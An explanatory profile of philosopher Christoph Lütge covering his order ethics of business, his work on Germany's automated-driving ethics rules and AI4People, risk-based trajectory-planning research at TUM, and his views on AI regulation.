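# Christoph Lütge on business ethics and AI governance

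## Who is Christoph Lütge, and what is order ethics?

Christoph Lütge (born 1969) is a German philosopher who works on business ethics and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He defends order ethics, the view that in a competitive society morality depends less on good character than on rules and incentives that work to everyone's advantage. He holds the chair of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and directs its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). In English he usually publishes as Luetge.

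According to *Prof. Dr. Christoph Lütge*, a profile on TUM's website, Lütge studied business informatics and philosophy, took his doctorate in Braunschweig in 1999 and completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at LMU Munich in 2005. He then held temporary professorships in Witten and Braunschweig before taking up the newly created chair at TUM in 2010. In 2016 the federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed him to the government's ethics commission on automated driving. He joined the scientific board of AI4People, a European forum on AI ethics, in 2018, and in 2019 became director of the IEAI, which TUM launched with money from Facebook.

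In 2021 the Bavarian cabinet under Markus Söder dismissed Lütge from the Bavarian Ethics Council, which advises the state government, after he had publicly criticised the COVID-19 lockdowns. A government spokesman said he was dismissed for repeated public statements incompatible with the responsibilities of the post. The council's chair complained that Lütge had made his personal opinions look like the council's, a charge he rejected in interviews. In *Und die Freiheit?* ("And freedom?", 2021), Lütge and the philosopher Michael Esfeld argued that governments had replaced medical measures with political coercion, and that lockdowns had no statistically detectable effect on the spread of the virus. Their evidence included comparisons between pairs of American states, such as South Dakota, which never locked down, and North Dakota, which by their account did. Such comparisons leave out too much,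 including timing, travel and voluntary changes in behaviour, to support so broad a conclusion.

### From character to rules

Karl Homann, a philosopher and economist who wrote an introduction to business ethics with Lütge, developed order ethics in the early 1990s, before Lütge became involved in it. The German name, *Ordnungsethik*, dates from the mid-1990s and alludes to *Ordnungspolitik*, the German word for policy that sets the framework of a market and leaves the results to the people trading in it.

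Lütge's argument starts from the complaint that the honest person is often the fool, as he put it in *Marktwirtschaft und Ethik* (2007), a lecture he gave in Nanjing. A firm that refuses to bribe, or that pays for cleaner production when its competitors don't have to, is in his word exploitable, because it takes on a cost that they avoid and they can undercut it.

Lütge wants to keep competition but change what it rewards, whereas one traditional answer is to ask everybody to compete less hard. He relies on a distinction he credits to Adam Smith, between the rules of the game and the moves in the game. The rules are the framework that binds all competitors, such as laws, standards and shared norms, and the moves are what each competitor does within it. Moral assessment applies to the rules. A move that follows them is in principle morally neutral, and whether the firm obeyed out of conscience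 or greed makes no difference so long as firms that disobey are penalized.

When a company pays a bribe, for example, Lütge asks why the bribe was profitable, whereas someone who thinks first about character sees a corrupt manager and prescribes an ethics course. Lütge points to tax law that lets a company deduct bribes as a business expense, as German firms could with bribes paid abroad until 1999.

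### Two firms and a fine

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each must decide whether to spend money on safety. If both do, each earns 3. If neither does, accidents scare customers away from both firms and each earns 1. If only one does, its rival undercuts it and earns 4, and the firm that spent the money earns 0. The table gives one firm's profit in each case.

| | Takes care | Is careless | Is careless and pays a fine of 2 |
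|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes care | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rival is careless | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without the fine, a firm earns 1 more by being careless than by being careful, whatever its rival does. So both firms are careless and earn 1 each, though they would earn 3 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. If only one firm becomes careful, its profit falls from 1 to 0 and its rival's rises from 1 to 4.

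With the fine, a firm in either row earns 1 more by taking care than by being careless, so both firms take care, earn 3 each and never pay the fine.

In this example, any fine above 1 would work if it were certain. If inspectors catch only some offenders, the expected cost of a fine of 2 outweighs the gain from carelessness only if they catch more than half. The law also has to reach both firms. If it reaches only one, that firm takes care and earns 0, which is less than it would earn with no law, while its rival abroad earns 4. Lütge therefore requires every such rule to bind all competitors alike and to be backed by real sanctions.

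On Lütge's account, the rule is legitimate because both firms go from 1 to 3 under it and so have reason to accept it, not because care is a virtue. Keeping to the rule is an investment, in which a firm gives up the quick profit from breaking it for an order that pays more over time.

Order ethics is a contractarian theory, meaning that it justifies rules by the agreement of those who live under them. Contractarianism is attractive because it does not need people to share a morality first. For example, a company owner may think he has done his duty by paying taxes, while a group of local parents think he also owes them a day-care centre. Neither side has any reason to give up its own convictions for those of a philosopher who calculates which answer produces more happiness overall. People who disagree about particular cases can still agree on general rules, partly because nobody knows in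 advance how an abstract rule will turn out for them.

Most of this comes from the American economist James Buchanan. John Rawls, the best-known contract theorist of the last century, imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Buchanan's parties do know who they are and what they own. They are not equals, and they agree only to what improves on their present position. This makes the theory easier to apply to real companies, but harder to defend on behalf of the weak.

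Lütge sees competition as good for society, not as a necessary evil that rules keep in check. In Nanjing, he said that even solidarity arises from self-interested action when suitable rules channel it. *The Ethics of Competition* (2019) makes the same case in its subtitle, *How a Competitive Society is Good for All*. *Business Ethics* (2021), the textbook he wrote with the economist Matthias Uhl, promises "an economically informed perspective", which had been part of his method from early on. He considers it an academic game to justify norms only in the abstract and never ask whether following them would put people at too great a disadvantage.

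### The case against moral surpluses

Many philosophers think that rules alone cannot hold a society together, and that citizens must also share certain virtues, views or capacities. In *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus*, Luetge (2015) calls this supposed extra requirement a moral surplus. He challenges the assumption that society needs one and proposes mutual advantage as its basis instead.

The surplus differs from author to author. Jürgen Habermas's theory depends on citizens who are willing to be persuaded by the better argument. Rawls's depends on a sense of justice. David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, but his theory depends on people with a settled disposition to keep their bargains with others who keep theirs. Even Buchanan hoped for some loyalty to the constitution itself.

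Lütge raises the same dilemma against all of them. Either society would be stable without the moral surplus, or the surplus erodes when incentives work against it. A sense of justice, for example, is unnecessary where people benefit from obeying the rules anyway. Where they don't benefit, those who act on it keep losing ground to those who don't, and over time it wears away. Lütge (2007) had already made this case in German, in *Was hält eine Gesellschaft zusammen?*, concluding that no moral surplus is immune to systematic counter-incentives. Lütge (2012) put it more bluntly in *Wirtschaftsethik ohne Illusionen*, listing the belief that morality can survive against incentives among the illusions of his field.

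Lütge grants that managers have moral motives but asks how long they can act on them. If the manager of one of the two firms values a clear conscience as much as 1.5 units of profit, she will take care whatever her rival does, because she gives up only 1 unit by doing so. But if her rival does not take care, her bank will see that her firm earns 0 while the rival's earns 4.

This objection applies only partly to one surplus, the empathy that is central to the British game theorist Ken Binmore's theory. By empathy he means the ability to see a situation from another person's position, which is different from caring about that person. In his theory, people use empathy to choose among several arrangements, each of which would be stable because nobody gains by being the only one to leave it. Since empathy in this sense requires no sacrifice, there is less for incentives to erode.

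Laboratory experiments lend some support to the erosion claim. In a study that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, and which Lütge cites, people repeatedly played a game in which everyone gained if all paid into a common pot, but each player did better by keeping their own money. In every round they could choose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could punish or reward each other at their own expense. Most began in the group without sanctions, where contributions collapsed. By the end, nearly everyone had moved to the other group and was paying in almost the full amount. Uhl and Hannes Rusch also discuss order ethics from an experimental perspective in a chapter of *Order Ethics*, a 2016 collection that Lütge edited with the philosopher Nikil Mukerji.

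Still, the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it treats rules as either strong enough to work alone or too weak to matter, and most real rules lie in between. If inspectors catch 40 percent of offenders in the two-firm example, the expected fine is 0.8, which leaves carelessness ahead by 0.2. A manager whose conscience is worth 0.3 to her will now take care, at a small competitive disadvantage. Here the surplus is necessary, because the rule would fail without it, and the pressure on it is so slight that it might last for years. Lütge's argument is strongest against philosophers who expect morality to withstand large and permanent losses, and much weaker against those who want a little decency to fill the gaps that enforcement leaves.

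### What firms owe where the rules run out

Order ethics has a separate account of the gaps that rules always leave. Lütge says that if rules covered everything, there would be no room for a special ethics of the firm, and Milton Friedman's notorious claim that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits would be correct. But many contracts are incomplete. An employment contract cannot list everything a good employee does. In an insurance contract or a long-term partnership, the parties may be unable to prove a breach in court, or suing may cost more than it brings in.

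A cautious party might refuse to sign an incomplete contract, but closing every gap would be ruinously expensive and would destroy the flexibility that made the contract attractive. Fairness and trust therefore serve an economic purpose, because they make it safe to deal with people whom no contract fully binds. Lütge calls incompleteness a factor of production if a firm handles it well. A reputation built over years serves as a pledge, because everyone the firm deals with knows that the public can destroy it if the firm cheats.

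The two-firm example shows when the pledge can be relied on. Suppose there is no fine, the firms meet every year, and each will abandon care for good once the other has cheated. Cheating then gains a firm 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and costs it 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Honesty pays as long as the firm values next year's profit at least a third as much as this year's, which is a modest requirement. But this assumes that the other side notices the cheating. Lütge concedes that informal sanctions work unevenly, and that their success depends on such things as a firm's market position, the structure of its industry and how easily someone can mobilise the public. A supplier unknown to customers, for example, has little reputation to lose.

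Lütge describes two strategies for firms facing a conflict between ethics and profit, and recommends both. In the competitive strategy, the firm binds only itself and tries to turn good conduct into an advantage, for instance by advertising it. In the other, which he names after *Ordnungspolitik*, the firm works for rules that will also bind its competitors. This second strategy keeps order ethics from being an excuse. A manager who says her firm cannot afford to stop polluting alone may be right, but she should then be able to say what she is doing to get a common rule. Lütge acknowledges that the theory also helps managers turn down demands that are presented as moral but that no firm could reasonably meet.

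Lütge expects standards to erode quickly across borders, where there is no world legislature, unless customers pay for them or firms organise. He prefers that companies form an association and commit to standards together, so that none can free-ride on the others. Ingo Pies, who works on a more economic version of the theory, has described with colleagues how oil companies first treated ethics purely as a cost, then adopted voluntary environmental and social standards, and later supported the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. The initiative aims to improve government in countries that depend on oil and minerals. Lütge concedes that rules companies make for themselves can weaken public institutions by taking the pressure for reform off governments, but he defends such rules as second best where a proper legal framework is out of reach.

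### Who makes the rules?

Self-interested firms have a reason to support the fine, because both prefer a world with it to a world without it. But each firm would like even better a fine that applies only to its rival, since the rival would then be careful while the firm itself could be careless and earn a profit of 4. Each firm therefore has an incentive to lobby for an exemption, so the dilemma that rules were meant to solve arises again when people write the rules.

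Peter Ulrich, who built up the rival school of business ethics at the University of St. Gallen, makes a version of this point. He accuses Homann's approach of economism, or letting the logic of the market decide what may count as a moral demand. In Ulrich's theory, a business's legitimacy takes priority over its success. Firms, like citizens, share responsibility for the market's framework, and they must act on it out of civic spirit without waiting until doing so is profitable.

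Lütge replies that people who write rules are not under the same pressure as people who compete under them. A legislator who votes for the fine loses no market share by doing so, and elections, protest and a free press give voters more influence over the rules than people had in earlier centuries. He also argues that the idea for a rule can come from anyone, including a moral philosopher or a novelist, as long as the finished rule gives everybody a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on morality.

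That answers the crude form of the objection, in which nobody has any moral motives at all, but some moral motives are still needed. Elections discipline politicians only if enough people inform themselves, although nobody gains enough from a single vote to make up for the effort. In the experiment in *Science*, likewise, the group with sanctions succeeded because some members spent their own money early on to punish free riders, when a purely selfish player would have left that expense to others. Order ethics requires far less virtue than Habermas or Rawls asked for, but the people who make and enforce the rules must have some from the start.

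### What about those with little to offer?

The other, deeper objection is that if mutual advantage justifies the rules, people who can bring no advantage to others seem to have no claim to the rules' protection. Gauthier openly accepted that such a morality leaves out animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities.

Less extreme cases are troubling too. Suppose a strong party has 8 and a weak one has 1, and by cooperating they could have 12 between them. Any division that leaves the strong party above 8 and the weak one above 1 makes both better off. An even split of the gain gives them 9.5 and 2.5, but a division of 10.9 and 1.1 meets the test of mutual advantage just as well, and a strong party that can do without the deal will push for it. Rawls's veil would have blocked this, since nobody behind it knows which party they will be, but Buchanan removed the veil.

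A defender of order ethics can point out that a rule must benefit every citizen, not just the average or the majority. Everyone has a veto, so a rule that sacrifices a minority fails. Long-term rules also restore some of the uncertainty of the veil of ignorance, because the healthy may fall ill and the rich may have poor grandchildren. Self-interested people therefore have reason to agree on insurance and a safety net. Lütge follows Homann in arguing that companies profit when poor countries prosper and should see those countries as assets.

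These replies cover people who might one day be useful, or whose misfortune could befall anyone. They do not cover a person whose severe disability is known from birth, because there is nothing left to insure against. A veto is also of little use to someone who will starve if the talks fail. Lütge limits the theory to situations in which cooperation creates a gain to share. Where one side can gain only what the other loses, he says, people must rely on sharing and sacrifice, and whether appeals for these work is a separate question. Supporting someone who can give nothing back is such a situation. That support may still come about, because the person has relatives and sympathisers who count the person's interests among their own, but it then depends on sympathy, which is a moral surplus.

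## What rules for machines has he helped to write?

According to a 2019 profile in Porsche's engineering magazine, Lütge knew AI only casually until 2016, when he rode in a highly automated car on the motorway from Munich to Ingolstadt. A signal gave the driver ten seconds to take back control, and Lütge wondered what the car would do if the driver did nothing. That autumn he began work on the German government's rules for such cars.

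### The German driving rules of 2017

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) first met in September 2016 and published 20 rules the following June. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired its 14 members, who included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the head of the German consumer federation and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Lütge was an ordinary member and chaired none of the five working groups. In *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, Luetge (2017) wrote that there had been few cases, if any, of a broad committee of independent experts producing such a code before regulation arrived. "Independent" overstates it, since two members were senior car executives, but order ethics does not object to companies helping to write rules that will bind them all.

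Under the rules, the state may license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Designers must use all the technology available to keep dilemmas from arising. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. The commission knew that this could go wrong, for instance if the damaged property were a road tanker that spilled its oil. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and because it expected the rule to reduce harm in most cases.

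When only human lives are at stake, an automated car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. In an interview for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Lütge imagined a child appearing on a narrow road between a rock face and a sheer drop. A human driver might choose to go over the edge, but a programmer must not make that choice for the driver, so the car should just brake as hard as it can.

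The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should matter. It refused to let a car kill one person to save several, but it accepted "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries". These positions look contradictory, especially in Germany, where the Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The commission answered that the airliner's passengers are identifiable, whereas a programmer doesn't know who will be in a future crash. If the program lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, everyone has a reason to want it beforehand, including the person who later dies because of it. Order ethics justifies rules in the same way. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

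But "by the same amount" is a strict condition. Suppose that cars always swerved towards the smaller group. Someone who usually cycles alone would lose by this, and a family that travels five to a car would gain, so the program would fail the Ethics Commission's test even if it saved lives overall. The commission also failed to agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many of them die, and it asked for more research. Lütge sounded more certain in his interview, where he said the commission had concluded that one can justify reducing the number of casualties. He added that severity matters too, and that a car shouldn't kill one person to avoid grazing several.

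The commission moved responsibility from the driver to the manufacturers and operators, and to the public bodies that decide on roads and law. It wanted ordinary product liability to apply to self-driving systems. Under that standard, if an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. Manufacturers must also keep improving cars they have already sold, where this is possible and reasonable.

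Lütge wants a black box in every car to record whether the human or the system was driving. He also wants a neutral body to keep a catalogue of scenarios with accepted standards, and perhaps to test cars against it before they go on sale. The interviewer had pointed out that rival manufacturers might choose different outcomes. A common catalogue would stop them from competing on whom their cars protect.

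Traffic Technology Today reported in 2017 that the German cabinet had adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) credits the commission's report with paving the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. The Act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It does not settle whether a car may hit one person to spare several.

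### AI4People's principles and the car industry

AI4People had the broader aim of setting out principles for all AI. In *AI4People: An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Lütge and eleven colleagues compared 47 principles from six earlier documents and found that most fitted the four already used in medical ethics: do good (beneficence), do no harm (non-maleficence), respect people's autonomy, and be just.

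They added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for what it does. Floridi and his co-authors argued that the other four principles depend on this one. If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, the applicant needs to know the reason to tell whether the decision was unjust, and whom to ask to get it corrected. The framework ends with 20 recommendations, mostly for European governments and institutions. They include checking whether courts can deal with harm done by AI, developing ways to audit AI systems, and creating an EU agency to evaluate AI products, much as the European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs.

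Lütge was one of thirteen people who wrote that framework, and he was lead author of its sequel for the car industry. In the sequel, *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) took seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI, such as safety, privacy and accountability, and turned each into separate recommendations for companies and for policymakers.

Their most precise advice is on when a human may take over from the car, which depends on the industry's levels of automation. Up to level 3, where the driver must be ready to step in, an override should work at any time. At level 4, where the car needs no help under defined conditions, the override should work only when it doesn't undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay, because a sudden intervention can disrupt a manoeuvre the car has already begun. At level 5, where the car can drive itself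 anywhere, no override is necessary, partly because requiring someone who can take over would exclude many of the people the car could help most, including those too old, too young or too disabled to drive.

This is a change from 2017, when Lütge said in his interview that it must be possible to deactivate automated control because people have a right not to submit to technology. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody has to use a level 5 car, but they conflict if such cars become the only practical way to get around. The Ethics Commission had also considered that outcome ethically questionable.

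Lütge and colleagues also warned that self-driving cars could learn discrimination from human drivers. They cited an American study of crosswalks in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before one stopped, and Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer. They therefore asked companies to test their software for differences in performance by skin tone, gender and age.

On other points they left the decision to others. They found no agreement on how much time a driver needs to take back control, so they asked each company to document and justify its figure. They also wanted to move past the debate about crash dilemmas and have cars make "a responsible balancing of risk" at all times, using factors such as speed, type of road user and angle of impact, but they did not say what makes a balance responsible.

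AI4People held a virtual summit on 2 and 3 December 2025, where it launched a playbook on applying ethical requirements to AI proportionately, according to Responsible AI UK's *AI4People Summit 2025* (2025). Burkhard Schafer, a law professor at Edinburgh and a co-author of the 2018 framework, chaired the working group behind the playbook, according to Edinburgh Law School's *New playbook for a proportional approach to ethical AI requirements* (2026). The playbook grew out of six workshops and gives guidance on how to apply ethical obligations, which the 2018 framework had left largely open.

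### The textbook, and machines that turn on their makers

*An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021), which Lütge wrote with Christoph Bartneck, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh, is a short open-access textbook for beginners. It explains what AI and ethics are, then covers trust, liability, privacy, self-driving cars and weapons. The chapter on business is mainly about risks, including systems that fail or enable fraud, damage to a company's reputation, legal exposure and the effects of AI on workers.

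In December 2019 Lütge told the lighting company ams OSRAM that machines would not turn against their programmers for decades, if ever. He thought people should worry more that existing systems are "actually stupid". He also thought that talk of superintelligence distracts from the ethical problems AI already causes.

The forecast has aged badly because it relied on the weakness of systems that have since become far more capable. The complaint about distraction could still be right, but he offered no evidence that people who worry about future systems neglect present ones. The remedies also overlap, since testing before release, a record of what the system did and a working override are useful whether a machine is incompetent or dangerously capable.

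In the same interview he said that AI makes decisions free of prejudice. A few answers later he contradicted this by warning that a system tested only on tall male engineers would be biased. His guidelines for the car industry also contradict it.

### Risk before the crash

Lütge also told ams OSRAM that most of the literature on crash dilemmas is superfluous because it is purely theoretical. These dilemmas come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) had already warned that the field would marginalise itself if the public thought such dilemmas were its only problem, and proposed risk management as an alternative.

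In 2021 Lütge developed that idea with Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler, Johannes Betz and Markus Lienkamp in *Autonomous Driving Ethics: From Trolley Problem to Ethics of Risk*. The ethics of risk concerns how to distribute risk among people before any accident, rather than whom to hit when a crash is certain. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist can leave more or less room. Moving further out makes the cyclist safer but may put the car's own passengers and the people in oncoming cars in more danger. Driving involves choices like this all the time, and almost none of them ends in a crash.

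Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) then turned the ethics of risk into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. Lütge did not co-write the paper, but Poszler worked at his chair and his institute helped to fund the research.

The program generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk each path creates for everyone nearby. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores age and gender, in line with the German rules. The program rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It then scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress, and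 takes the one with the best overall score.

The program uses four principles to score risk. The first is the average risk to everyone involved. The second is inequality, which the program measures as the average gap in risk between each pair of people. The third, an idea from Rawls, is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The fourth is responsibility, so the program gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule.

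An invented example shows how the first two can conflict. A car can make either of two manoeuvres, and the table gives the expected harm of each to a cyclist and to the car's passenger.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 0.0080 | 0.0002 | 0.0082 | 0.0078 |
| Manoeuvre B | 0.0024 | 0.0060 | 0.0084 | 0.0036 |

A car that minimises total risk takes A, though the total is almost the same for B, and A puts nearly all the risk on the cyclist. A car that minimises inequality takes B. If average risk and inequality are weighted equally, A scores 0.0041 + 0.0078 = 0.0119 and B scores 0.0042 + 0.0036 = 0.0078, so the car takes B, which has the lower score. It would take A only if average risk were weighted more than 42 times as heavily as inequality.

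Suppose the cyclist has run a red light, and the program therefore counts only half of her risk in the average. Average risk then needs to count only 2.8 times as much as inequality for the program to choose A. Lütge defends treating rule-breakers differently, and told ams OSRAM that studies show people accept this more readily than any other way of choosing. But Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

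They tested the program in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish program that minimised only the risk to its own car, and with a standard program that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight.

In the 100 highest-risk cases for each group, they found that their program put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car itself was about the same. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, however, the ethical and selfish programs did similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole, which they attributed partly to the small number of accidents. The test therefore shows that the program redistributes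 estimated risk as its designers intended, but not yet that it prevents many injuries. TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) announced that road tests with a research car called EDGAR would follow.

Other researchers have since built on the program and criticised it. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used its way of calculating risk to train a driving agent by trial and error, and report that their agent created less risk than the systems they compared it with. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, commented on the program in the journal that had published it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the main complaint in the debate that followed, which is that the program takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly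 conflict.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the program estimates risk only from the car's point of view. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver cannot know that. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that used only its own estimate of the risk with one that balanced that estimate against the risk as other road users saw it. The risk to the second car was 7 to 9 percent higher, but the risk to each of the other road users was 8 to 22 percent lower. The comparison did not include the Munich program, and they had to set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car. Still, the blind-spot case is common enough on real roads that a fair distribution of risk should account for it.

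The dilemmas also remain. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair have written a book on how to regulate them, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes its message that the public has to decide whom cars should save as a hard pill to swallow. The ethics of risk makes such cases rarer, but a program that ranks every path by risk also ranks the paths in which somebody dies. The weights used in the ranking then determine how the car resolves the dilemma, whether or not the people who chose them had considered it.

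### Are the principles too vague to enforce?

A common objection to AI ethics codes is that anyone can sign them because they don't commit signatories to anything. Brent Mittelstadt made this objection in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). It applies directly to AI4People's framework, because he argued that principles work in medicine for reasons that don't carry over to AI. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long experience of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence, while AI developers have no equivalent aim, experience or penalty.

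The German ban on weighing people by personal features answers the objection best, since it is now law and an inspector can look for violations in the software. Violations may still be hard to identify, because a car may need to recognise a child to predict that the child will run into the road. Lütge has asked whether "person" is enough as a category or whether cars must also recognise children, old people and wheelchair users. Finding such information in the system would not prove a violation, so an inspector would have to check how the car uses it.

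Some of the guidelines for the car industry are easier to enforce than others. A regulator could enforce the advice on overrides now, but could do little with a "responsible" balance of risks. The Munich program replaces that phrase with formulas, but does not specify the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. As the example shows, the choice between A and B depends on the weights. The Munich researchers want society to agree on them, and also suggest that individual users might choose their own.

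Individual choice is a strange proposal from Lütge's institute, because order ethics predicts that it would fail. In the example, the passenger faces a thirtieth of the risk under A that they face under B. A buyer who can choose the weights has every reason to choose A, and a manufacturer that refuses to offer A will lose customers to one that does. If every buyer chooses A, everyone is in more danger when walking or cycling. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017, in an article that Lütge cites, that this is a prisoner's dilemma and that the state should therefore impose one ethics setting on all cars. By Lütge's own theory they are right, and the weights should be set in the rules of the game.

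## How does he think AI should be regulated?

Lütge's theory points to one binding standard for all manufacturers of self-driving cars, but he is warier of legislation on AI in general. In *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, published in 2019 by the German research centre DWIH New York, he said that regulation "should be approached with caution at this point". Digital markets were changing quickly, and he wanted it to be clear beforehand that a rule would achieve its aim. A rule that stifled a technology would also sacrifice its potential benefits. He therefore favoured "ethical guidelines first", with all parts of society involved.

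He did not object to binding law as such. In the same interview he defended the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. He thought it could increase trust in digital technology without holding it back, and that a revised version could become a model for other regions. One of his reasons was that the GDPR gave people a relatively clear framework for selling their data, but the law does not set up a market in data. It sets out when organisations may use personal data, and gives people rights such as seeing and deleting what an organisation holds about them.

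That December he told ams OSRAM that legislation is "just one of many paths", and a long and hard one. He relied more on companies. His "basic premise" was that ethics is in their own interest because it helps them spot the risks of AI early. By the standards of order ethics, that interest covers only some risks. A bank has much more reason to find out that its credit software is turning away good customers than that it is treating a minority unfairly but profitably. Lütge did add that no company could manage alone, and that business, science and civil society had to work together.

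During the COVID-19 pandemic, he helped found the Global AI Ethics Consortium, a group of researchers from several universities. He said in IEAI's *AI against covid-19* that political decisions need to be based on ethical standards. On this view, guidelines provide a basis for law but do not replace it.

### Europe's AI Act

By 2022 the European Parliament was debating the AI Act, which Lütge cautiously welcomed. He told Diario Judío, a Mexican Jewish news site, that it was time for European standards similar to those in Germany's driving law, and that he thought Europe was on a good path. But he wanted people to watch the new law's costs as well as its benefits. He said Europe was "not alone in the world", naming the United States and China, and should try to avoid rules that kept it from using the opportunities of AI.

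Order ethics partly supports this worry, since a law that bound only European developers would be like a fine that applies to only one of two competitors. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because it applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American developer has the same duties in Europe as a French one, though it can still do things in the US that the Act prohibits in Europe.

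Lütge's main objection to the European approach is its timing. In an interview with dSPACE, a German company that makes test systems for vehicle electronics, he defined ethics as risk management and said it did not mean "complying with principles at all costs". He complained that Germans refuse to permit autonomous driving until they are ready for every conceivable situation, and said they should abandon this "everything-or-nothing mindset". He expects automated cars to prevent many accidents, so he considers waiting a risk too.

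Yet he also complained to dSPACE that uniform directives were years overdue. Drivers in Delhi leave much less room between vehicles than drivers in Germany, which can affect how engineers program a car, and cars in Europe often cross borders. By his estimate, AI guidelines around the world agree on 80 to 85 percent of their abstract principles. Those principles don't specify how many metres a car should leave beside a cyclist, and he wanted a common rule for that distance.

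### What companies owe where the law is silent

Lütge has written about such gaps with Alexander Kriebitz, a colleague at TUM. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020) treats human rights as a standard for companies that develop or use AI. This standard does not depend on new legislation. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights even where a state fails to enforce them. For example, a company whose facial recognition works badly on dark skin could not defend itself by saying that no AI law forbids this.

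In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022), Kriebitz, Raphael Max and Lütge argued that the Act leaves gaps that ethical conduct or later legislation has to fill. Until legislators decide whether a car may hit one person to spare several, for instance, each manufacturer has to decide for itself and take responsibility for its decision. Under order ethics, the manufacturer should also work for a common rule, so that its competitors cannot profit from making a less ethical choice.

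Human rights also protect people whom mutual advantage leaves out. But a firm that withdraws a discriminatory product still loses sales to competitors that keep selling it, unless customers or courts punish those competitors.

### A pause, weapons and loss of control

Lütge has said much less about the most powerful AI systems. In the spring of 2023 about 3,000 people signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to training them. Urs Gasser, a colleague of Lütge's and an expert on the governance of digital technologies, rejected the idea in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) and argued for an AI inspection agency. Lütge himself does not appear to have taken a public position on the letter.

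He has spoken about many of the newer topics. TUM's *Selected Presentations Prof. Christoph Lütge* lists a 2023 lecture in Tokyo on the ethics of ChatGPT, a 2024 panel on generative AI at the Munich Security Conference, a panel at the 2025 security conference on AI in armed conflict and the protection of civilians, and a 2025 consultation in Oxford on AI and human rights. The titles don't show where he stands on, say, weapons that select their own targets. The IEAI now runs a Space and Defense AI Hub, according to the menu on IEAI's *Psyche.AI*, but that is a decision about the institute's research, not a statement of his views on military AI.

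Lütge told ams OSRAM in 2019 that he wanted to work out ethics guidelines with programmers and not from an ivory tower. He made the same point in a 2024 interview listed in IEAI's *Press Resources & Downloads*, titled *Keine Ethikrichtlinien am grünen Tisch entwickeln* (roughly "Don't draw up ethics guidelines at a desk").

He has published little on superintelligence and loss of control. His clearest statement is still from 2019, when he said that machines turning on their makers was decades away, if it ever happened. That forecast bears on his view of regulation, because starting with guidelines assumes that there will be time for a second step.

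### The law in late 2026

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the chapter on general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, followed that summer. It requires developers to document their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

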